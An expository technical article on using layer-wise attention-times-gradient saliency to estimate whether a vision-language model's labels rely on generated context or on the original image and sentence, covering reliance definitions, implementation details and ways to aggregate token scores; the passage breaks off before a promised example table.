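# Using Layer-wise Saliency to Compare a Vision-Language Model's Reliance on Generated Context and on Its Original Input

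## The question: does the label come from the generated text or from the image and sentence?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers use such models to label pairs of an image and a sentence, typically social-media posts, for properties such as sarcasm or sentiment. Several systems published since 2024 do this in two stages. First, a model writes text about the pair, called the *generated context*, such as a description of the photo, an explanation of the joke or background knowledge about a place. Then a model receives this text in one prompt with the image and sentence, called the *original input*, and predicts the label from all three.

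The label alone does not show which source the model relied on. The model may have taken the answer from the generated context and barely used the photo, or it may have used the photo, making the added text redundant. Layer-wise saliency estimates this from the model's internal computations. At each layer, it multiplies each attention weight by a gradient and adds up the products by source. Judging such an estimate requires knowing what the systems do, a little about how they compute, and what it means for a label to rely on a source.

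### The procedure in use

Sentiment classification gives the plainest version of this question. In *WisdoM*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for prompt templates that request historical, cultural, scientific and other background. A vision-language model such as LLaVA-v1.5 used a template, the image and the sentence to write the context. A classifier then predicted the label from the image, sentence and context. In one example, a tweet reading "Aleppo before and after" showed two photos of the same street. A small specialised classifier called AoM labelled the sentiment towards Aleppo neutral, but corrected this to negative when it was also given a generated paragraph about the Syrian civil war. In another example, LLaVA-v1.5 by itself correctly labelled a photo of a young man in a kitchen with a cup of coffee as neutral, but got the label wrong when the prompt included generated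 context that discussed the benefits of coffee for memory and mood.

In *VLLMs Provide Better Context for Emotion Understanding Through Common Sense Reasoning*, Xenos, Foteinopoulou and colleagues (2024) drew a red box around a person in a photo and had LLaVA-1.5 explain which emotions fit that person. They then gave the photo and the explanation to a classifier they had trained to recognize emotions. The original input here is the image alone, with no sentence.

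Sarcasm detection often needs knowledge that neither the image nor the sentence contains. In *Think Twice Before You Judge*, Jana, Kundu and Singh (2025) had a vision-language model write three rationales for each post: one about the image, one about the text and one about the two together. They requested each rationale separately because a single request led the model to mix image details into the text-only rationale. In *SEAF*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add only background about a post's people and events to its text. They keep generated image descriptions out of that text because the descriptions mostly repeat what the image features already contain. Both systems end in trained classifiers with several branches, whereas the analysis in the following sections fits best where one model processes all the input as a single sequence, as LLaVA-v1.5 does in *WisdoM*.

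A variant of the procedure drops the image after the first stage. In *Multimodal LLMs see sentiment*, da Silva, Harrison and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini describe photos and a fine-tuned text classifier label the descriptions. Human annotators labelled one photo, probably of a tourist train, positive, but the system labelled it negative. The description included the phrase "thick white steam is billowing from the smokestack" and a more positive remark about industrial heritage and natural beauty. The researchers conjecture that the mention of steam outweighed the rest. Deleting the phrase and running the classifier again would test this. In the full two-stage procedure, the photo is still available at the second stage, and the open question is whether it affects the label.

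### A running example

Suppose someone posts a photo of a flooded street with the sentence "Lovely day for a picnic". In the first stage, a model writes, "The street is under water, so nobody could picnic there. The writer means the opposite of the words." In the second stage, the prompt contains the photo, the sentence, this explanation and a question asking whether the post is sarcastic. The model answers "sarcastic".

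Models process input as tokens, small units such as a word, part of a word or a patch of an image. Suppose the photo takes up 576 tokens, the sentence 6, the explanation 24 and the fixed wording of the prompt 30. Each of these four sets of tokens is a *token group*. The prompt has 636 token positions in all, and the model predicts the label from the last one, the *target position*.

### What happens inside the model

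*Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) explains that vision-language models typically consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and the connector converts these into image tokens, which are vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model takes the image tokens and text tokens as one sequence and predicts each next token from the ones before it.

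The language model is a stack of layers. Every position holds a vector, and every layer updates that vector, partly by letting positions read from one another. The reading takes place in several *attention heads* that work in parallel. In head $h$ of layer $l$, position $k$ gives position $j$ the *attention weight*

$$A_{h,l}(k,j)=\frac{\exp(q_k\cdot \kappa_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le k}\exp(q_k\cdot \kappa_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

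where $q_k$ and $\kappa_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the head computes from the contents of the two positions. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that one position gives out in one head add up to 1. The head then collects a third vector, $z_j$, from every position $j$, multiplies it by the weight and passes the sum to position $k$. The weights for all pairs of positions form one matrix per head and layer, and saliency methods such as *GLIMPSE* (2025) start from these matrices.

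The sum in the formula stops at $k$ because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The order of the prompt therefore matters. If the photo comes first, then the sentence, then the explanation, the sentence tokens can attend to the photo and the explanation tokens can attend to both. When the target position attends to the word "water" in the explanation, the vector at that word may already contain information from the photo, which then reaches the target position indirectly.

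Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector already at a position, instead of replacing that vector. This is called a *residual connection*. It means that information that reached the target position in an early layer can stay there, even if the source has no attention weight at that position in any later layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the target position into one raw score, or *logit*, for each token that could come next. Suppose each label is a single token and only the two labels are possible. If "sarcastic" has a logit of 2.0 and "not sarcastic" a logit of 0.5, the *logit difference* is 1.5, and the probability of "sarcastic" is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, about 0.82. The *loss* measures how badly the prediction fits a given label. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of that label's probability, which is about 0.20 for "sarcastic" here. A *gradient*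 is the rate at which the loss, or a logit, changes when one quantity inside the model changes very slightly and everything that does not depend on it stays fixed. In the example, raising the logit difference by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.018. The gradient with respect to an attention weight is defined in the same way, and a saliency score is the product of the weight and that gradient.

A researcher can also intervene on the attention weights through *attention blocking*, which means preventing chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions in some layers and observing the output. In the running example, one might block the target position from attending to the 576 image tokens in layers 10 to 20 and see whether the logit difference falls. This is a narrower change than removing the photo, since the sentence and explanation tokens can still attend to it.

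### What reliance means

*Reliance* is how much the label, or its score, would change if a source were absent or different. It is a counterfactual quantity: it compares the actual run of the model with another run. Write $D(v,s,c)$ for the logit difference given image $v$, sentence $s$ and generated context $c$. With $c'$ and $v'$ as replacements, reliance on the context and on the image is

$$R_c = D(v,s,c)-D(v,s,c'),\qquad R_v = D(v,s,c)-D(v',s,c).$$

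Suppose $D$ is 1.5 for the flooded street. It falls to 0.9 when neutral filler replaces the explanation, but only to 1.2 when a photo of a sunny park replaces the flood photo. Then $R_c$ is 0.6 and $R_v$ is 0.3. The label stays "sarcastic" both times, so counting changed labels would miss both drops.

Measured reliance on the context depends on what replaces it. If the replacement were the false statement that the street is dry and the writer is looking forward to lunch, rather than filler, $D$ might drop to −0.4. Reliance on the context would then be 1.9, and the label would flip. A reliance figure is therefore close to meaningless unless the replacement is reported with it. The figures for the separate sources also need not add up to the effect of removing them together. If the explanation repeats what the photo shows, the model may need only one of them, so removing either alone changes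 little and removing both changes a great deal.

A further choice arises only in the two-stage procedure, because the generated context depends on the image. When swapping the photo, one can keep the old explanation, as in the formula for $R_v$, or let the first stage write a new one. Keeping the old explanation isolates the image's effect in the second stage, while writing a new one gives its effect on the whole system. In da Silva and colleagues' design, the second-stage effect is always zero because the classifier gets no image, although every label ultimately depends on a photo.

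A high reliance on text can have more than one cause, as an experiment on conflicting sources shows. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages, step by step, and recorded the log-odds between the two answers. The preference moved smoothly away from whichever source they degraded. A simple sum predicted it well for most of the models:

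$$s_J=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0.$$

Here $s_J$ is the log-odds in favour of the text's answer, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, each measured with that source alone, $\pi_0$ is the preference with neither source, and the two $\beta$s are fitted weights. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, the weight on visual evidence was larger than the weight on text evidence on all three datasets. The model still favoured the text on photographs of real-world scenes. The passages there supplied 2.88 times as much evidence as the images, and after weighting, the text's contribution was still about 1.9 times the image's. On scanned documents the ratio was only 1.44, the weighted contributions were nearly equal, and the model favoured the image.

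So a model can follow the text because it favours text, or because the text states outright what the image only shows. The second cause may apply to generated explanations, since they also state things outright. The experiment's numbers do not apply to them, however, because its passages contradict the image on purpose and the formula treats the two sources as independent given the answer. That independence is doubtful when the text was itself generated from the image.

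### Attention, saliency and accuracy are different quantities

An attention weight is the share of its attention that one position gives to another, but the information it collects there may not affect the label. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) criticizes methods that use attention alone because the high-weight tokens they pick out may not have influenced the prediction. For example, if the target position gives the word "picnic" a weight of 0.3, but the vector it collects there raises both labels' logits equally, the logit difference does not change.

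Saliency uses the gradient to account for the effect on the output, but it is still an estimate from a single run, whereas reliance compares two runs. The difference matters because researchers have drawn conclusions about reliance from saliency. In *WisdoM*, Wang and colleagues concluded from a saliency measurement on LLaVA-v1.5 that "context outweighs image and sentence" in the final prediction. That is a claim about reliance, but the calculation behind it doesn't remove the image or the context.

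Accuracy is the easiest of the three to mistake for reliance, since papers on added context nearly always report it. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Understand Multimodal Sarcasm?*, Wang, Zhang and Jing (2025) added a list of detected objects and related concepts to the prompt. This text came from an object detector and a database of commonsense links, so it is not generated context in the strict sense. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 41.1 to 60.3 per cent. The model itself was unchanged, so the added text must have changed at least 19 per cent of its labels. The test set holds 959 sarcastic posts and 1,450 others, so a system that always answered "sarcastic" would have an accuracy of 39.8 per cent and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 56.9 for the sarcastic class. Without the added text, LLaVA's scores were close to these, at 41.1 and 57.4. Much of the gain could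 therefore come from LLaVA answering "sarcastic" less often, with little use of the information about each post in the added text.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when a model relies heavily on the generated context. In *WisdoM*, simply adding the context to LLaVA-v1.5 lowered accuracy on one Twitter dataset from 74.6 to 73.7 per cent. That small drop could come from a handful of changed labels, or equally from hundreds of corrections and slightly more new errors.

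Comparisons between separately trained classifiers measure reliance even less directly. Xenos and colleagues report a mean average precision of 29.19 from the image alone, 34.25 from the generated text alone and 38.52 from both. These figures suggest that each source holds information the other lacks. But because they come from different models, they don't measure how much worse the combined model would do on a given photo if its text changed.

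### Why the answer matters

If the label depends mainly on the generated context, a mistake in the first stage can make the label wrong even when the image shows the truth. Jana and colleagues give this risk as a reason for their design, since generated rationales may contain hallucinations (statements the input does not support) that can mislead a model relying on them blindly. Their classifier therefore has one branch that never receives the rationales.

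*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow text that conflicts with an image, by pairing images with matching, corrupted and irrelevant text. Most of the models tested, and the open ones in particular, preferred the text in more than half of the conflicts. Qwen2-VL-7B did so less often, but it preferred corrupted text in 29 per cent of cases and correct text in only 13 per cent, so it was no better at discounting the bad text. The tendency also varied between models in the later experiment by Barua and colleagues, where Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash leaned towards the text less than the other two models did.

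*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) contains the test closest to the two-stage procedure. In each conversation, a model's description of a picture is followed by a question about the picture. The researchers insert a false description and check whether it causes a wrong answer, even though the model has the picture as input throughout.

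Generated context can do harm without being false. In *WisdoM*, the remarks about coffee were general claims about health, irrelevant to a picture of a man in a kitchen, but they still led the model to abandon a correct label. *WisdoM* addresses this by using the context only in uncertain cases, where the probabilities of the top two labels without context are within 0.3 of each other. Even then, it moves only part of the way towards the new prediction. With this rule, LLaVA-v1.5 reached 75.6 per cent on the same Twitter dataset, higher than its score without context.

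## Computing the score: attention multiplied by gradient, layer by layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the score its usual form in *Label Words are Anchors*, a study of how text-only language models classify sentences. For layer $l$ it is

$$I_l=\Bigl|\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{h,l}\odot G_{h,l}\Bigr|,\qquad G_{h,l}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the whole prompt. $A_{h,l}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$, with one row and one column for every position in the prompt. $G_{h,l}$ is a matrix of the same size that contains the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention weight, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. Summing the products over the layer's $H$ heads and then taking the absolute value of each entry gives the layer's *saliency matrix*, whose entry $I_l(k,j)$ scores the attention from position $k$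 to position $j$.

In the running example, each layer has a 636 × 636 matrix. Each row corresponds to a reading position, and each column to a position being read. No position can attend to a later one, so every entry above the diagonal is zero, as *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) notes for its own use of the formula. Row 636 therefore holds the entries for everything the target position reads, while column 636 has at most one nonzero entry.

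Published versions of the formula contain errors that matter to anyone who re-implements it. *WisdoM* defines its index pairs with the context position first and the prediction second. Under its own convention, these pairs select entries above the diagonal, which causal masking sets to zero. Its plotted scores are not zero, so the code presumably uses the other order. *WisdoM* and *METER* (2026), a benchmark for causal reasoning, also print a transposed attention matrix next to the gradient, without the $\odot$. Taken literally, that is a matrix product, which sums over reading positions and does not give a score for each pair. Both papers describe a score for each element of the attention matrix, so they almost certainly mean the elementwise product.

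### Why the product estimates the effect of removing a weight

Take a single attention weight, call its value $a$, and treat the loss as a function of that weight alone. Taylor's theorem gives the loss with the weight set to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}(0)=\mathcal{L}(a)-a\,\mathcal{L}'(a)+\tfrac{1}{2}a^2\,\mathcal{L}''(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is some number between 0 and $a$. Dropping the last term leaves

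$$\mathcal{L}(0)-\mathcal{L}(a)\approx -a\,\mathcal{L}'(a).$$

Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient and reversing the sign gives a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if that weight were removed. The weight supports the label if the original product is negative and works against it if the product is positive.

Suppose one head at the target position gives the word "water" a weight of 0.30, with a gradient of −0.50. The product is −0.15. By this estimate, zeroing the weight would raise the loss from 0.20 to 0.35 and lower the probability of "sarcastic" from 0.82 to 0.70. The real effect can be larger or smaller. If the logit difference is linear in this weight, zeroing the weight reduces the difference from 1.5 to 0.68 and raises the loss to 0.41. The loss then rises by 0.21 rather than 0.15, so the estimate is too low by more than a quarter.

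Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues used the same approximation in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) to decide which parts of an image-recognition network to delete. They neglected the last term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because the ReLU, a type of unit common in those networks, tends to keep it small. The second reason does not obviously apply to attention weights, whose effect on the loss passes through the softmax functions of later layers.

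It helps to see what the gradient consists of. Call the weighted sum that a head passes to position $k$ $o_k=\sum_j A(k,j)\,z_j$, with $z_j$ as before. The gradient for one weight is then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A(k,j)}=z_j\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial o_k}.$$

It is large when the vector at $j$ points in a direction to which the loss is sensitive at $k$. The gradient runs back through all later layers, so it also accounts, to first order, for the changes in those layers that follow from a change in $o_k$.

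Multiplying the gradients by the attention weights and summing along the row gives $o_k\cdot\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial o_k$, a score for the whole head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, computed this kind of score by multiplying each head's output by a mask variable, equal to 1 in normal use and 0 when the head is off, and differentiating the loss with respect to the mask. Wang, Li and colleagues cite that paper for the Taylor expansion, although it scores whole heads rather than single weights. The saliency matrix divides a head's score among the tokens it attended to. This adds information because two heads with very different attention patterns can have similar importance when their outputs are comparable, as *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) observes.

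### Zeroing a weight is not the same as masking a token

The Taylor estimate approximates the effect of setting one attention weight to zero after the softmax and leaving the others unchanged, so the weights in that row no longer add up to 1. The usual way to remove a token is to mask it before the softmax, which then redistributes its weight to the remaining tokens in proportion to the weights they already have.

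The two can give quite different answers. Write $g_j$ for the gradient at position $j$ and $\bar g$ for the average gradient over the row, weighted by attention. To first order, the loss changes by

$$-a\,g_j\quad\text{(zeroing)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a}{1-a}\,(\bar g-g_j)\quad\text{(masking)}.$$

With the figures for "water" and a row average of −0.40, zeroing raises the loss by 0.15 and masking by only 0.04. Masking has a smaller effect because it redistributes the attention on "water" to the other tokens, which push towards "sarcastic" nearly as strongly. If every token carried the same vector, masking one would change nothing, but each would still have a nonzero saliency score.

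Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, zeroed attention weights in text classifiers and then rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They argued that without rescaling, the output shrinks towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, so the measurements may not represent the model's normal behaviour. *Visual Thoughts* (2025), a study of step-by-step reasoning about images, blocks attention by setting the mask to minus infinity before the softmax, which redistributes the weights automatically. It also computes saliency scores on the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The blocking results and the saliency scores need not agree even if the Taylor estimate is perfect, because they concern different interventions.

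Masking a token throughout a model removes it at once from every layer and head, for every position that could attend to it. Each saliency score estimates the effect of a single attention weight, so the sum of the scores predicts the effect of masking only to the extent that the individual effects are additive.

### Running the computation

The first stage runs once, and its text goes unchanged into the second-stage prompt for every later measurement. If the model samples its text at random, a second run would produce a different explanation, which could itself change the scores. The next step is to record which positions belong to each token group. In LLaVA-type models, a single image marker in the written prompt expands to 576 tokens inside the model, so positions counted in the written prompt are 575 too low for everything after the image.

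The analyst next runs one forward pass, with the software set to keep every layer's attention matrices and their gradients. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, must be off. The analyst then picks the number to differentiate and runs one backward pass, which yields the gradients for all layers and heads at once. No parameters change. Michel and colleagues note that computing their head score takes the same two passes and is no slower than training.

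In each layer, we multiply the attention weights by their gradients, combine the heads and read the row for the target position. For the flooded street example, this gives 636 numbers per layer, one for each position in the prompt. How to combine them into one figure per token group is a separate decision, because sums, unlike averages, favour large groups.

The relevant row is that of the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the label. *WisdoM* calls the destination of the flow the "prediction label". If an analyst appends the label to the prompt and uses the label token's row instead, the scores measure information flow into that token once the label is already there.

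Computing the score requires a model with open weights, because commercial interfaces return text and at best some token probabilities, never attention matrices or gradients. Only the second-stage model has to be open. The generated context can come from a closed model, since it enters the second stage as ordinary text. If an open model replaces a closed classifier, the scores are valid only for the open model.

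Memory is the usual obstacle. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 that *WisdoM* uses has 40 layers with 40 heads each. At 636 positions, its attention matrices hold about 650 million weights, which take up 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the gradients take up the same amount again. Memory use grows with the square of the prompt length, so a prompt ten times as long, which several high-resolution images can easily produce, would need about 130 gigabytes for the weights alone. Processing each layer's gradients as the backward pass reaches it, and keeping only the target row, avoids storing all the gradients at once.

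Most current software also doesn't make the matrices retrievable. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention are fast because they work through the softmax in small blocks and never store the full matrix. The simple remedy is to switch to the library's plain implementation, called "eager" in Hugging Face's Transformers, which is slower and uses more memory. Alternatively, one can use the gradient expression above to compute the target row from only the vectors $z_j$, the gradient at the head's output and the target position's own attention weights. Recomputing those weights from the query and key vectors takes 636 weights per head instead of 404,496.

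A quick test catches most mistakes in the code. Multiplying one attention weight by 0.99 and rerunning the forward pass should change the loss by about −0.01 times the product of the original weight and its gradient, before taking any absolute value. If the loss does not change at all, the stored matrix is probably a copy that the model does not use.

### Which quantity to differentiate

The formula uses the loss, but any single number that the model computes from the prompt can replace it, and this choice determines what the score measures.

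If the loss is computed on the correct label, the score measures how much each attention weight helps or hinders the model in reaching the human annotators' answer, so the data must be annotated. When the model gets a post wrong, the score describes what would have brought it closer to the correct label, which may have little to do with how it reached its own answer. *WisdoM* describes the quantity it differentiates only as "the loss function", so it is unclear whether it used the correct or the predicted label. On Twitter2015, one of the datasets for which it reports scores, LLaVA-v1.5 had an accuracy of 76.3 per cent when the context was simply added to the prompt, so the two labels would differ on nearly a quarter of the posts.

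The score of the predicted label better suits the question of where the label came from, and it needs no annotation. Serrano and Smith differentiated the probability of the class that their model chose, on the view that an explanation can be faithful even if the decision is wrong. *GLIMPSE* uses the raw logit of the target token, but a raw logit can rise together with the logits of competing tokens. The words "Is this post sarcastic?" in the template may raise the logits of both labels equally, relative to all the other words the model could produce. Saliency computed from the predicted label's logit would then assign importance to the template for this increase, although the template does nothing to decide between the labels.

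The logit difference cancels such shared effects, so it can be used to explain why the model preferred one label to another. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses nearly the same measure, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of its rival, which equals the logit difference when each label is a single token. Using the logit difference here also puts the estimate in the same units as reliance, which was defined earlier through $D(v,s,c)$ as a change in the logit difference. However, someone has to choose the rival label. For the tweet about Aleppo, which has three possible labels, negative against neutral is the informative pair because the classifier moved between those two.

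When only two labels are possible, the loss depends only on the logit difference, so the two quantities rank the sources of a single post identically. Averages over many posts can still differ because loss gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident.

A label that spans several tokens, such as "not sarcastic", has several target rows because the model predicts each token from a different position. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) defines a separate loss for every generated token, the negative logarithm of its probability given everything before it, and so obtains a row of scores for each. Wang, Li and colleagues used only the first token of "Abbreviation", the one label in their data that spans several tokens. Asking for an option letter, as *WisdoM* does in its prompts, avoids the problem if the gradient is computed for the letter itself.

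### Combining the heads

Suppose a layer has two heads that both attend to the word "water" from the target position. The first has a weight of 0.30 and a gradient of −0.50, and the second has a weight of 0.10 and a gradient of +1.20. The products are −0.15 and +0.12. The formula takes the absolute value after the sum, which gives a score of $|-0.15+0.12|=0.03$. Taking it before the sum would give $0.15+0.12=0.27$, nine times as high.

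The lower figure, about 0.03, estimates the net change in the loss from zeroing both weights. The higher figure measures the combined size of the two heads' effects for that word, regardless of direction. A token's net score may be near zero because no head uses the token, or because strong heads have opposing effects that cancel.

Opposed heads do occur in practice. Gao and Gao studied models of three to four billion parameters that classify sentences after a few labelled examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads in the upper layers copy the matching label towards the answer, while about two dozen others, which they call brakes, push against the most recent label. Removing the brakes nearly triples the model's preference for the right answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head in the layers they screened changed that preference by more than 0.12 (in natural-log units), but removing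 the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90. If heads of both kinds attend to the same token, a score that sums over heads first will hide most of their effect.

Papers differ on whether to sum or take absolute values first. The scene-safety paper and *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025), which deals with hallucination in vision-language models, sum first. *WisdoM* and *METER* take absolute values first. A footnote in *Label Words are Anchors* reports that the two orders gave quite similar results, but this is little evidence that they would do so for a vision-language model with generated context. The sizes of scores are not comparable between papers that use different orders.

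A further variant discards negative gradients before multiplying. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* does this and then averages over heads, and *GLIMPSE* also weights the heads by their importance. The result then depends on the sign of the quantity being differentiated. In the example, using the loss keeps only the second head, which works against the label, while using minus the loss keeps the first. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* starts from a cross-entropy loss and says that large positive gradients mark useful connections, which is true only if the sign is reversed at some step.

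Whether to sum or average over heads matters less, because within one model the two differ by a constant factor. Wang, Li and colleagues write a sum but describe an average. The safest practice is to store the signed product for every head in the target row, which takes little space, and to report the score with absolute values taken both before and after combining heads. A large gap between these two scores points to the layers where heads cancel.

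### Where the method comes from

Serrano and Smith tested the product of attention and gradient in 2019, before the formula appeared, on small classifiers that sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic or predicted the ratings of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. They removed the inputs to the final attention layer one by one, in order of estimated importance, until the decision changed. Ordering by gradient, or by attention times gradient, often changed the decision after far fewer removals than ordering by attention alone. The product did slightly better than the gradient alone in many cases, so most of the improvement came from the gradient. Raw attention can also be misleading in vision-language models. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers removed image tokens from LLaVA models and found that many with high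 attention weights did not matter to the flow of information into the text.

Wang, Li and colleagues applied the product to *in-context learning*, in which a prompt contains a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new case to label. They wanted to know how information from the demonstrations reaches the answer, so they computed three averages from each saliency matrix. $S_{wp}$ is the mean score from the demonstration text to the label words that follow it, such as "Positive". $S_{pq}$ is the mean from the label words to the target position. $S_{ww}$, the baseline, is the mean over all remaining pairs of words.

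They took these measurements on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) using four text datasets: SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews), TREC (question types), AGNews (news topics) and EmoC (emotion in dialogue). Each run had 1,000 test cases and one demonstration per class, and they averaged the results over five random seeds. In the early layers $S_{wp}$ was high and $S_{pq}$ was low, while in the deep layers $S_{pq}$ dominated. Both usually exceeded the baseline. This led them to hypothesize that label words act as anchors, which gather information from the demonstrations in the early layers and pass it to the target position in the deep ones.

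The researchers also ran an isolation test on GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J (six billion parameters). They set every attention weight from a label word to the text before it to zero, in either the first five layers or the last five. They then measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most probable next words overlapped with the original five. Isolating the label words in the first five layers changed the output markedly. Isolating them in the last five layers, or isolating random other words instead, had little effect.

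This supports the first half of the hypothesis, but the evidence for the second half is more mixed. In the deep layers, the target position's attention to each label word predicted the model's choice well, with a score approaching 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. But this is a correlation, and it uses attention weights without gradients. A compression experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the demonstrations with the stored vectors of only the label words and the formatting words, such as "Review:". GPT-J then gave the same label as with the full prompt in 89 per cent of cases, and its accuracy fell only from 56.8 to 55.6 per cent. With randomly chosen words in place of the label words, agreement was 49 per cent, and the best of 20 random choices reached 71 per cent.

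Later work has narrowed the claim about label words. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) controlled which parts of the demonstrations the test case could attend to, always leaving the label words visible. For Llama 2 7B, average accuracy over six datasets was 36.0 per cent without demonstrations. Access to the demonstrations' content words added 1.9 points, access to template words such as "Answer:" added 31.3, and access to punctuation and other stopwords added 23.4. Content words contributed mostly indirectly, through the vectors at the template and stopword tokens. The 2023 paper's results hint at this too, since its compression failed when it kept the label words without the formatting. This is a reason to give the prompt template its own token group and report its score when analysing generated context.

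How the information travels also depends on the task. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed the same saliency score in layer 14 of LLaMA-7B for two tasks. One was naming a country's capital, which a single demonstration makes clear, and the other was sorting strings of letters by length, which takes several demonstrations to infer. In both, the highest scores ran from the answers in the demonstrations to the last position of the prompt. They then copied vectors from a normal run into a run with uninformative demonstrations. Copying the vector at the last position restored performance on the capital-city task but left string sorting near chance. Copying the vectors at all the answer positions raised sorting to 66 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the normal run. The saliency scores, which peaked in much the same place for both tasks,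 had not revealed this difference.

Gao and Gao find the same broad pattern in newer models, but at different depths. In their account, heads in layers 10 to 23 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers write the class of each example sentence into the label token after it, and heads in later layers read it from there. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first seven layers carried almost none of this effect, whereas the first five were decisive in the isolation test on GPT2-XL. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the models, labels and interventions all differ, but a layer range from one model is no guide to where to look in another.

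*WisdoM* applied the method to vision-language models with generated context. It replaced the 2023 study's label words with the generated text, then compared the flow to the prediction from that text with the flow from the image and sentence. It did not repeat the isolation test.

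## Turning token scores into a comparison of sources

To compare the explanation with the photo in the flooded-street example, an analyst must reduce each layer's 636 token scores to one number per source. How the analyst combines the scores can reverse the result.

### Assigning positions to groups

Every position should belong to exactly one token group, so that the group totals add up to the layer's total. Any token that isn't part of the image, sentence or generated context goes into the template group. This group includes the system prompt (general instructions to the model, usually at the start), the question, the list of possible labels, the words that lead into the answer, and special tokens that mark the start of the sequence or the edges of the image.

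*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* lists the token positions in each group for three models, a practice worth copying. In LLaVA-1.5, the system prompt occupies positions 0 to 34, the image occupies 35 to 610, and other text occupies the rest. The image occupies only 32 positions in MiniGPT-4 and 65 in mPLUG-Owl2. The ranges for mPLUG-Owl2 start at position 1, so its first token is not in any group.

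Grouping all text after the image is too coarse for a two-stage prompt, because it mixes the sentence and the context with the question and the lead-in to the answer. The lead-in can have a very high score. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* uses prompts that contain an image caption, a series of generated judgements about things in the scene and a lead-in such as "Final risk level:". In a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the lead-in accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the flow to the prediction in both the shallow and the deep layers. When the researchers blocked information flow, the model sometimes answered with words outside the five risk levels. They concluded that the lead-in restricts the answer to valid labels. This is another reason to differentiate the logit difference rather than a raw logit.

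Generated context sometimes needs splitting too. In the same model, the one-word verdicts in the generated judgements ("negative", "neutral", "positive") accounted for more than 40 per cent of the flow in the middle layers, while the share from the clauses they referred to stayed low throughout. If an explanation ends with "so the post is sarcastic", the words that state the label should form a separate subgroup. Otherwise, a high score for the context could mean either that the model used the explanation or that it copied the label.

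Tokenizers can merge the end of one group with the punctuation or space after it, so the analyst should tokenize the whole prompt at once and assign any token that straddles a boundary to the template. The target position also attends to itself. *Label Words are Anchors* excludes these self-pairs by counting only pairs in which the token being read comes before the token attending to it. Including or excluding them is workable, but the choice changes the layer's total, so the write-up should state it.

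### Which flows exist

For a source group $X$ and a destination group $Y$, the relevant entries of the saliency matrix are

$$P_{X\to Y}=\{(k,j):k\in Y,\ j\in X,\ j<k\},$$

with the reading position first, as before. Three flows end at the target position: from the context, from the image and from the sentence. They cover the *direct paths*, meaning what the target position reads straight from the tokens of a source. Two more, from the image to the context and from the sentence to the context, cover the first leg of an *indirect path*, on which information from the original input reaches the target position through the context tokens. In the running example, the three direct flows contain 24, 576 and 6 pairs, and the two indirect ones contain 13,824 and 144. The flow from the template to the target position should appear next to them.

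The image-to-context flow covers only the second stage. The explanation depended on the photo when the first-stage model wrote it, but second-stage saliency scores don't measure that dependence.

The order of the prompt determines which of these flows can exist. All five flows are possible when the image comes first, then the sentence, then the context. If the context comes before the image, the context tokens cannot attend to the image, so the image-to-context flow has no pairs. If the sentence comes after the context, the sentence-to-context flow also has no pairs. Code that divides by the product of the two group sizes will print 0 for a missing flow, which readers could mistake for a finding about the model.

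Order also affects the flows that do exist. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* found that image tokens close to the instruction text received disproportionately high attention, and attributed this to rotary position embedding, which these models use to encode the distance between tokens. Context placed just before the question may have the same advantage. Rerunning some of the posts with the sentence and context swapped roughly indicates how much of a ranking comes from position, although the swap also replaces the sentence-to-context flow with a context-to-sentence flow.

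### Sum, mean and share

Suppose the target position's scores in one layer come out as follows. This prompt is longer than the one in the running example.

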